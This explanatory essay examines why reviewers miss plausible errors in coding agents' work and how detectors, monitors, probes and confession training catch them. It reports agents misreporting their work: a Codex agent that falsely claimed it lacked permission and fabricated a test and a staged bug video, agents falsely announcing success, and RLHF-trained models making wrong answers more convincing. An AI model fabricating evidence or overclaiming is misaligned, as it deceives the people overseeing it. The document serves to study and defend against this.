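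The Vendetect reviewer could see that the program's output had vanished, but the Anaconda patch may have had no visible effect. A Fedora contributor who took a quick look at the kernel's code thought the option merely repeated the default setting. The maintainer therefore had little evidence besides the agent's explanations. Martin Kolman, who works on Anaconda, said the team had spent a lot of time reviewing pull requests from what looked like an eager new contributor, whose replies were a bit weird but still plausible.

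### Missing warning signs

Reviewers often notice a mistake because something around it looks careless, such as a vague description or a missing test. A plausible error has no such signs. Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that a working change also used to be some evidence that its author understood the code, because a programmer working without AI who changed unfamiliar code without understanding it would probably fail. An agent's change can pass every automated check and get a reviewer's approval without anybody understanding it.

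Tests are also a weaker sign of care than they used to be. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu quotes the compiler engineer Em Chu, who says models seem to write tests to the standard of "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review".

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) provides the best experimental evidence. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is post-training that rewards a model for answers people would rate highly. Human ratings are expensive, so developers usually train on an automatic substitute. The researchers tested whether this training makes a model's wrong answers more convincing.

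For programming, the researchers first watched how people judge programs, and found that their evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, averaging 2.4 per program. To imitate this in training, they gave the model a reward of 1 if its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem, and 0 otherwise. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model had written before and after training, without knowing which were which. The students had ten minutes for each program, could run it and write their own tests, and earned more for correct judgements.

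In a second experiment, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its supporting argument. Wen and colleagues trained the model in two ways, once on ratings of similar arguments and once on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site.

| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training | All judgements that were wrong, before | All judgements that were wrong, after |
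|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Questions, trained on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |

After training, the share of the model's programs that student evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were correct hardly rose. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain the difference.

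The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. The trained model also made fewer of the simple errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

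However, its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and a more tangled structure, so evaluators gave up on following the logic and relied on their tests. A program can therefore be harder to read while showing fewer signs of error.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward caused the problem, not reward-based training in general. The result supports part of the apparent-success explanation, because training with the flawed reward made answers look right without making them right. But the experiment did not test whether graders mark an agent down for admitting a gap.

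The experiment used small models that are now old, problems from programming exercises, and only ten students. The programming reward came from two easy tests, not human ratings, so the programming half of the experiment is about training on incomplete tests. This makes it more relevant to coding agents, which developers commonly train on tests.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system more than it deserves and so to check less. Spinellis distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person accepts a wrong suggestion, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out. A respondent in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that reviewers might make errors of omission by assuming the reviewing bot would have mentioned any other issue.

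Checking less can also be a reasonable response to the cost of checking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites five experiments on decision-making by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people engaged more with the task when verification was cheaper or the stakes were higher. The trade-off can be written as a simple rule. Let p be the chance that a change is wrong, q the chance that a careful check would expose the error, D the damage it would do, and c the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile on average if

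p × q × D > c.

Suppose that one change in five is wrong, an error takes ten hours to repair, and a careful check takes half an hour. If the check would expose 70% of errors, it saves an average of 0.2 × 0.7 × 10 = 1.4 hours of repair, well over the half hour it takes. If the errors are so plausible that the check would expose only 20%, it saves 0.4 hours, which is less than it takes. Plausible errors are therefore harder to find and also give reviewers less reason to look carefully. Reviewers have even less reason if someone else will have to do the repair.

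In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers read code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. If automation bias simply made people careless, they should pay less attention to such code. The study had 32 practitioners from 20 organisations review four Python files of about 77 lines each while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all the code before ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot existed, but labels attributed some passages to an invented tool, CodeForgeAI. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so any difference in how they read it came from the label or from the prompt printed in it.

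Participants spent more time looking at code with the label, about 5 seconds more on a six-line passage that normally took 15 seconds and about 15 seconds, or 60%, more on a more complex 25-line passage. Many said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eyes moved across it in jumps of the same length as in unlabelled code, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as equally thorough reading.

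Reviewers' accounts of their reviewing were also unreliable in the other direction. One test manager, who trusted AI more than people to get the logic right, reported paying little attention to labelled code unless there was time to spare, but eye tracking showed that the manager spent more time on it.

These results count against a simple form of automation bias, at least among people who know that researchers are watching them. They don't show whether the extra time helped, because Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not measure how many each person found. Earlier research they cite linked longer looks at faulty code to finding more bugs, so the extra seconds may have helped. They also cite a study in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a patch was machine-generated. This makes sense if somebody else wrote the tests, but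 in the date import from the opening section, the agent's test contained the same wrong guess as its code.

### Anchoring on the agent's explanation

Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgement too close to the first information one receives. A reviewer who reads the agent's description before the code starts with the agent's diagnosis, and may easily check only whether the code fits it, not whether it is right. In the date import, the code did what the description claimed, but the description was wrong about the customer's dates. Vendetect's author also looked at Claude's bug report first, and at that point the recursive function looked faulty to him. A report also mentions only a small part of the work, so it can draw attention away from the rest.

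*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study that found a similar effect on attention. When expert developers reviewed code with the help of reviews written by a language model, those reviews redirected their attention. The developers found more minor issues, but the help did not increase the number of serious issues they found. It also saved them no time and made them no more confident in their reviews. The study is only indirect evidence about misleading work reports, because the anchor was a set of comments on the code rather than the author's description of it.

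A good explanation can make a recommendation more persuasive whether or not it is correct. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), participants trusted an AI reviewer more when it highlighted the relevant lines and explained its reasoning beside them than when it gave no explanation. Explanations in ordinary review comments made no significant difference to trust. Higher trust scores do not show that participants made better decisions, because people can also trust a wrong recommendation.

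*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also cites Fok and Weld, who reviewed earlier research and concluded that explanations help only insofar as they let people verify an answer. In the invented example of the failing invoice test, "the test had a race condition" gives a reviewer nothing to check, whereas "All the failures happened between midnight and 1 a.m." can be checked against the times in the log.

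A reviewer can start from the user's original prompt, which the agent did not write. In the eye-tracking study, 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt printed in the label. Five treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, seven used it as documentation, and two did both. Checking the code against the prompt would reveal that an agent had done something other than what the user asked, but it would not help with a request such as "Fix the race condition in the invoice test", because the wrong diagnosis is already in the prompt.

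### Missing background knowledge

Reviewers can't detect some errors without knowing a particular fact about the project. Vendetect's author knew that the structure of the input kept the recursion shallow, but a reviewer who didn't know this might have accepted Claude's diagnosis. Trail of Bits compares changing an old program to renovating a century-old building, where a contractor needs to know which walls carry weight before removing any.

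A small example in the same article shows how hard such errors are to see. The author asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate a function from the programming language C into Python. The function adds 1 to a whole number, and all three models produced the same obvious translation. But an ordinary whole number in C has a maximum value, and the language does not define what happens when a program exceeds it. Python's whole numbers can keep growing, so the two versions differ when the input is C's maximum value.

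A reviewer who compares the two functions line by line will find a perfect match. The difference matters only if the program reaches such large numbers and another part of it depends on what happens then, and the reviewer can't learn either from the function itself. The translation is fine for most programs, so a reviewer would also be wrong to reject every change with a theoretical difference like this.

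Reviewers may not realise how much they are missing. Spinellis cites research on the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a mechanism much better than they do. In the original experiments, students explained devices such as sewing machines and can openers. He suggests that the illusion could also apply to algorithms and software designs, and that junior programmers are at greater risk because judging one's own understanding takes the same skill as the task itself. This is reasonable, but he gives no experiment that tests it on code review.

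### Workload and fatigue

Even a reviewer with the necessary knowledge needs time to apply it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, ran the survey. CodeRabbit sponsored it, and because it sells AI code review, it benefits from the impression that human reviewers are overwhelmed.

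| Subject | Respondents' answers |
|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | 50% said that each developer opened at least 25% more since adopting AI tools |
| Size of pull requests | 67% said they had grown |
| Review capacity | 45% called it the biggest bottleneck in delivering software |
| Speed of review | 38% said it had slowed since adopting AI, 25% that it had sped up |
| Manual review | 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it |
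| Understanding | 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones |
| Depth of review | 58% understood the intent but not every detail; 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests |
| Context | 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge a change's effect on the wider system |
| Priorities | 68% said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny |

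Most organisations in the survey still have a person review the code, but that person often approves changes without understanding every detail. Reviewers did not always fully understand human-written code either, and the survey gives no comparable figure for how often that happened. Only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks defects that reach production, so many organisations probably have little data on whether their reviews work.

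If a team receives 25% more pull requests and each is 25% longer, its reviewers have 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56 times as much code to read. If they have no extra hours, the time available per line falls by 36%. Participants in the eye-tracking experiment had enough time to spend longer on complex code when they thought an AI had written it, but these reviewers would have to read faster. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, whose company profits from this conclusion, told Kerner that reviewers skim because reading so much code closely would leave no time for their other work.

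In the Fedora case, the fatigue came from arguing with the agent. An agent can answer an objection in seconds, but the maintainer has to read each answer and work out whether it is true. Unlike a long discussion between two people, this one could tire only the maintainer, and merging the change was one way to end it.

### Manufactured evidence

A careful reviewer who has doubts may ask for proof, but an agent can fabricate that too. In mid-2025, Luu asked OpenAI's Codex to find which change had introduced a user interface bug. It first named a change from outside the period he had specified. After one or two more obviously wrong answers, it named a plausible one. When he asked it to prove or disprove this theory, it reported that it had written a test and confirmed the result.

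Luu then asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment with the whole system running. Codex falsely claimed that it lacked permission and offered a video from a browser-automation tool instead. In the video, the feature worked before the suspected change and failed after it. Luu found the video convincing, but something felt wrong, so he tried both versions by hand and found that the change had not caused the bug. Codex had built an artificial browser environment that imitated the failure.

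This is one person's account of a model that is now old, so it can't show how common such fabrication is, but it shows why asking for more evidence may not be enough. In response to Luu's requests, the same agent produced an answer, then a claimed test and finally a video, each harder to dismiss than the last. The forged logs in Al Hasan and Biswas's collection of user complaints are a simpler form of the same problem. Luu still has agents produce videos and similar evidence when a person will review their bug reports, because he finds this somewhat reduces false reports.

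Fabricated evidence also misled evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Both versions of the question-answering model invented support for wrong answers, but the earlier version's support was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The trained version once invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed with the wrong answer because of the "statement and statistics". Evaluators could check the passage, but they had only three minutes to do so.

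### How much a lower catch rate matters

To illustrate the effect of weaker review with invented figures, suppose agents submit 100 changes, 20 of them wrong, and reviewers approve all 80 correct ones. The outcome then depends on how many of the 20 wrong changes they catch.

| | Reviewers catch 70% | Reviewers catch 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes stopped | 14 | 7 |
| Wrong changes that reach users | 6 | 13 |
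| Share of approved changes that are wrong | 7% (6 of 86) | 14% (13 of 93) |

Halving the catch rate from 70% to 35% more than doubles the number of errors that reach users, from six to 13 per 100 changes. To get back to six without better review, the agents would have to make only about nine wrong changes per 100 instead of 20. Even if the error rate and catch rate stay the same, a team that doubles its output to 200 changes lets 26 errors through.

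The two rates are within the range that Wen and colleagues measured, although on different tasks. Evaluators caught about 70% of the model's wrong programs before training and about 52% after it. They caught about 35% of the wrong answers from the question-answering model trained on similar arguments. At the programming rates, reviewers would miss about six of the 20 wrong changes before training and about ten after it. Real reviewers are likely to do better than the student evaluators when they know the project well, and worse when they are rushed.

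### Evidence that reviewers resist, and that human code has the same problem

Developers often object to or discard what an AI produces. In the public coding sessions described earlier, they interrupted the agent or objected to its output on about half of their prompts. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) studies agents' pull requests that failed on GitHub. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research finding that developers ultimately keep only 52% of AI-generated suggestions. In that research, however, developers often accepted a suggestion at first and removed it later, so their first look did not reliably screen out unwanted suggestions.

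Developers are also selective about AI-written advice. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 60% of valid comments from human reviewers on GitHub led to code changes, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid comments from AI tools, depending on the tool. This is evidence against a general habit of deferring to machines. But the study covered comments, which are easy to ignore, and rejecting a finished change with passing tests takes more effort.

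None of these figures measures the share of wrong changes that reviewers approve. A maintainer may reject a correct pull request because nobody wants the feature, and a team can reject half of all agent changes and still merge most of the plausible errors. A study could measure that share by starting with changes independently shown to be wrong and counting how many of them reviewers had approved.

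People also make plausible errors. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites work showing that programs written by Codex, OpenAI's early code model, shared common mistakes with human-written code. It also cites a more recent study that identified ten bug patterns in model-written code that differ from those in human code. Reviewers' experience with human mistakes therefore helps them with some agent errors, but it may not prepare them for others.

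Reviewers may be too generous to human authors. A game developer in the eye-tracking study said that strangely complex code written by a person probably had a reason behind it, but the same code from an AI would immediately seem suspicious. People can also exploit a maintainer's trust. Kolman compared the Fedora episode to the attack on the compression software XZ, discovered in 2024, in which a contributor gained the project's trust through harmless changes before adding malicious code.

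Luu goes further and argues that human review was never a strong defence. He spent the first decade of his career at the processor company Centaur, which did not review code by default and shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. He estimates that typical software companies, which rely on review, ship perhaps a thousand times as many bugs per person. This estimate is rough, rests on personal experience, and compares processors with different kinds of products, such as web applications. Centaur could also do without routine review only because it tested so heavily, with about as many test engineers as designers and roughly 1,000 machines generating and running tests around the clock.

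## Which checks catch plausible errors and which miss them

Every check on an agent's work compares two things, such as a report with a transcript or a program's output with an expected result. It can reveal an error only if the two differ, so it misses any error that affects both in the same way. In the date import from the opening section, the agent's test passed because the expected result contained the same wrong guess as the code.

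### Comparing the report with the transcript

Overclaims are the easiest plausible errors to check, because the evidence against them is already in the transcript. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector on GPT-6 Astra to check for them. The tool receives a complete work report and the transcript that precedes it. It picks out the claims that the transcript could confirm or refute and checks each one, guided by the researchers' list of common false claims. For a claim of completion, for example, it checks whether the work covers everything claimed. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and quotes its evidence.

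For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 real reports. FaithDetector caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims (recall), and the plain request caught 59.71%. Of the claims FaithDetector flagged, 90.93% were unfaithful (precision), compared with 78.75% for the plain request.

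Suppose a batch of reports contains 1,000 claims, of which 200 are unfaithful, roughly the proportion in this sample.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 174 | 119 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 26 | 81 |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake | 18 | 33 |

A reviewer who checked only the 192 claims FaithDetector flagged would find most of the unfaithful claims with about a fifth of the work. The reviewer would miss the unfaithful claims among the 808 that weren't flagged, about 3% of them.

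In one report, an agent said that a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught this error, but the plain request missed it. One of FaithDetector's false alarms was about the installation command claim described earlier, which the researchers had accepted.

The same team wrote the list of false claims, built the detector and labelled the test data, so the detector and the labels may share errors, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the list and how much from the more structured procedure.

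A program can check some claims without a model. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues used a program to check which files had reached the agent. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) extends this idea by requiring every claim to name its source. If an agent claims that a user's savings goal is $20,000, a program compares that figure with the stored one. If a claim needs interpretation, a separate model checks it using only the claim and the cited passage. The system rejects any claim whose source it cannot retrieve, such as a statement that the agent emailed a report when no record of the email exists.

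Checking claims one by one can't reveal what a report leaves out. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) argues that omissions become visible only when the report is compared with a set of items fixed in advance. A team could require every report to list the tests run, the files skipped and the known risks. Reviewers would then notice if an agent left out the risks, although the agent could still write "none".

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside a coding agent and turns its transcript into a map, so that people can follow the evidence themselves. The map links each claim to the actions that support it, the files those actions produced and the tests that checked them. In one of the paper's two examples, an agent added a path-finding function to a Python library, and its first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing points,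 and added that handling and another test. In its final report, the agent mentioned one passing run, but the map showed which test covered which behaviour.

A model draws most of these links and can get them wrong, so Kim and colleagues keep the original records visible. They did not measure whether the map helps reviewers find more errors.

All these methods treat the transcript as correct. They can catch an agent's claim to have run a test that it never ran, but not a total that matches the tool's output and is wrong because that output was incomplete.

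### Comparing the answer with the tools' output

Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor for agents whose tools fail. Once an error appears in a run, a second, stronger model reviews each step and can send the agent advice. When the agent submits an answer, the monitor puts it through four stages:

1. **Grounding.** A program extracts the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tools' output. It objects if none of them is there.
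2. **Restating.** If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to state its result again.
3. **Recomputing.** For sums, averages and counts, a program repeats the calculation from the rows the agent retrieved. This happens before stage 1 can reject the answer, because a correct total often appears in no tool output.
4. **Drift.** A model checks whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

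An objection sends the answer back to the agent, which may revise it once. The researchers first tried asking a model whether each answer was fabricated. That version rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones, because the model was judging facts it had no way to check.

| | No monitor | Monitor without stage 4 | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all faults | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
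| Fabricated answers, all faults | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Fabricated answers, partial data | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

The monitor never acted in 224 of 324 runs with partial data, because it starts only after a visible error and a shortened table doesn't produce one.

Starting earlier would not have been enough. For the agent described above that added up only half of a revenue table, the recomputing stage would use the same incomplete rows and get the same wrong total. The answer would also pass the drift stage because it addresses the right question, and the instructions for that stage state that the numbers are already verified.

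A separate row count would help only if it bypassed the faulty tool, and the monitor has no stage that does such a count. The monitor also sometimes rejected correct answers because its recomputing stage misinterpreted tasks that asked for a converted total.

### Comparing the answer with other answers

Sometimes a model answers from memory and there is no tool output to compare with. One can then ask the same question again and see whether the answer changes. The best-known method of this kind is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024. The software collects several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

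H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so differences in wording don't count.

Suppose a model answers the earlier question about the cancer drug sotorasib ten times, naming one protein variant six times and another four times. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and about 1.61 if they split evenly among five meanings. When the entropy is high, the model may be guessing.

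Farquhar and colleagues scored semantic entropy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording. The models tested are now old. The researchers also said that the method does not help with systematic errors.

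In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this limitation matters. They asked four models trivia and science questions, sampled 15 further answers to each, and separated errors that varied from errors a model repeated every time. They also tested probes like those described earlier, which read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the models and question sets.

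| Method | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's own activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The way the researchers chose the repeated errors almost guarantees that semantic entropy will miss them. If every answer is the same, the entropy is zero, just as it is for a fact the model knows well. The method can score below 0.5 because some right answers vary a little. Larger models made fewer errors that varied, but the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. Comparing a model's answers with each other may therefore become less useful as models improve.

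Probes are less accurate on errors that a model makes repeatedly, but they still detect some of them. A probe learns to recognise activation patterns that tend to accompany wrong answers. When a model has learned a falsehood thoroughly, its activations look more like those for a true answer.

A second model helps because it often makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. But models can also share mistakes. All five models in the package-name study described earlier invented the same 104 names.

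In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues used probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model was still writing. For each token, the probe takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, using learned weights, and turns it into a probability. For Llama 3.3 70B, this simple probe scored 0.87, a version that also adjusted the model slightly scored 0.90, and an adapted form of semantic entropy scored 0.71.

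Another model used web search to label the probes' training examples. On text with planted errors, that model found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details, so the probes learned from imperfect labels. The probes also look for invented facts about the world, which is a different task from checking whether an agent ran its tests.

A high AUROC can be misleading for probes that detect dishonest agent runs. The probe for falsified reports in *AgentDecept* had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification when the alarm threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold was set to flag 1%. A company with millions of honest runs would have to accept many false alarms or miss most of the falsified reports.

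Outsiders can't read the activations of most commercial models, but they may be able to probe a different model that reads the same text. *AgentDecept* replayed runs by Google's Gemini through an open model and probed that model. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also found that a probe can detect unsupported text from the activations of a model that read the text but didn't write it. These activations reflect only the text the second model sees, so they can't supply a missing fact about the customer.

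A developer can compare repeated answers without special software by running an agent several times on the same task. If some runs read the dates month first and others day first, the disagreement shows that the date order was never specified. But if every run reads them month first, the developer gets no sign that the agent was guessing.

### Comparing the code with its behaviour

Unlike most writing, code can be checked by running it. Gao and colleagues list static analysis, which examines code without running it, and feedback from running the code and tests among the ways to reduce code hallucinations. Static analysis can find a call to a function that doesn't exist, but it can miss an error that swaps days and months, because the program is still valid code.

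Running the program tests the agent's explanation against something the agent didn't write. This is how Vendetect's author discovered that a convincing fix produced empty output. But the reviewer has to run the right version under the right conditions. In one session Yang and colleagues examined, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" in production, but the health check had succeeded for an older version and the new one had not yet started.

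Tests have a similar weakness, since they cover only the cases somebody thought of. In another session, an agent had to make sure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all had the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests passed, and the agent announced, "All tasks complete." But if a table already had a certain kind of key, the code stopped before adding the indexes. The agent had missed this case in both the code and the tests.

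Direct measurements of tests that agents write for their own code are scarce, so the argument against relying on such tests rests mostly on the cases above and on simple reasoning. Suppose an agent guesses the date order and is wrong half the time. If it uses the same guess in its test, the test catches none of the wrong imports. If a second agent writes the test from the request alone and guesses independently, the test will fail half of the wrong imports. It will also fail half of the right ones, but even those failures show that nobody has established the date order. A test written by someone who has asked the customer catches every wrong import. Two copies of one model will often make the same guess, so a second agent probably helps less than this calculation suggests.

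Independent tests can also measure the wrong thing. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes building tasks for diagnosing agents, each with an automatic checker. Every checker had to accept a reference solution and reject a run in which the agent did nothing. Over 1,451 rounds of building, 349 candidates failed this requirement. A reviewer then compared the remaining checkers with the task instructions and rejected 638 more. In 323 rounds the checker did not test the requested outcome, and in 565 an agent could pass without doing the intended work.

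The agent's test in the date import would meet the first requirement, because it failed on the old code and passed on the new. That pattern, which developers often take as a sign of a good test, shows that the test responds to the change. Somebody still has to compare the test's expected result with what the customer needs.

### Using models as reviewers

A team short of reviewers might ask another model whether the agent succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested this on simulated customer service, where a database shows whether the agent changed a booking or issued a refund. Of 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with the agent falsely claiming success.

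Advani had five models judge a sample of runs under five sets of instructions. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed, reached an AUROC of only 0.64 at separating false successes from real ones, up from 0.58 with the message included. Telling the judge exactly what the task required did not help. Among failed runs, the judges rated those with confident endings as more complete than those in which the agent admitted failure.

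A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. A team that examined only the most suspicious tenth of the runs would find 72% of the false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. But the classifier, unlike the judges, had learned from labelled examples of the same kind of work. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.7.

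Advani reports that judges also failed on AppWorld, the simulated apps described earlier, where the best one scored 0.54. This result is much weaker evidence because the judges were asked whether the agent had completed the task, and it had failed in every run. A perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5, since the runs differed only in whether the agent admitted failing.

The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and FaithDetector's results show that a newer model can do much better when it compares individual claims with the record. The tests differ too much to show whether the newer model or the method matters more. A grader that skips the comparison can still make serious mistakes. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent studying two historical texts that reported a "robustness check" based on a catalogue of 44 passages. Its code contained only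 about 20 scores, which the agent itself had assigned, and no catalogue. The model that graded the report gave it full marks.

There is little direct evidence on how well current models review their own code. Kaynar and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which models that corrected themselves without outside information often made their answers worse. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, asking a model whether its own answer was true was a poor way to catch the errors it repeated. GPT-5-mini also didn't benefit from reviewing its own plans in the app tasks described earlier. None of these experiments involved code review, but in each a model had trouble correcting itself without new information. An agent has a better chance of catching its errors if its self-review includes running the program or reading another file, because it can then learn something it didn't know.

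### Training models to confess

Another option is to train the model to admit its faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model is told to write a confession that lists what the answer should have done, assesses whether it did so, and notes any doubts. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting that it cheated.

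In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after the sentences, but the lengths were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. This appears to be a share of all answers, so the share of violations it failed to confess would be higher. For example, if the model broke instructions in 20% of its answers, it would have failed to confess 22% of the violations.

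OpenAI also trained the model with a weak grader that it could fool. The model's answers got worse while appearing to improve, but its confessions became more accurate. This supports the idea that false reports come partly from what training rewards, since the same model reported more honestly when it was rewarded only for honesty.

Almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. Confessions should therefore work best on overclaims, where the agent can see the record of what it did, and worst on guesses it mistook for facts. In the date import, an agent could sincerely report that it had nothing to confess. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and trained the model only on a small scale.

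### What a human reviewer can do

A reviewer can start with the few claims that determine whether to merge or deploy a change, and ask for the record behind each one. Yang and colleagues suggest questions to ask. If the agent says the work is complete, which requirements and conditions did it check? If it reports a clean result, what did the full output contain? If it cites a successful test, which version did the test run on? If it names a cause, what rules out the other causes? They recommend asking these questions routinely, because plausible errors rarely look suspicious. Nobody has yet tested whether the questions improve reviewers' decisions.

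If the agent's evidence is narrower than its claim, the reviewer can ask for a narrower claim. For the agent that tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, Yang and colleagues propose reporting the test result and stating that startup in the real program remains unchecked. The next reader then knows what to try first.

A model, preferably one that didn't write the code, can help find claims worth examining. It should have the transcript and check the claims one at a time, since asking generally whether the agent succeeded is a weaker test. The reviewer can also ask the agent which of its statements rest on assumptions. The answer can reveal some assumptions, but it is weak evidence that the remaining statements are well founded, because the agent may not recognize its own guesses.

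The most valuable evidence about a change comes from outside the agent's work. A reviewer can count the rows in the original table, run the program on real data, or get an expected result from the customer. In the date import, the reviewer could have opened the customer's full file, which contained dates such as 25/04/2026 that must have the day first. If she had only the three-row sample, she could have asked the customer whether 03/04/2026 was in March or April.
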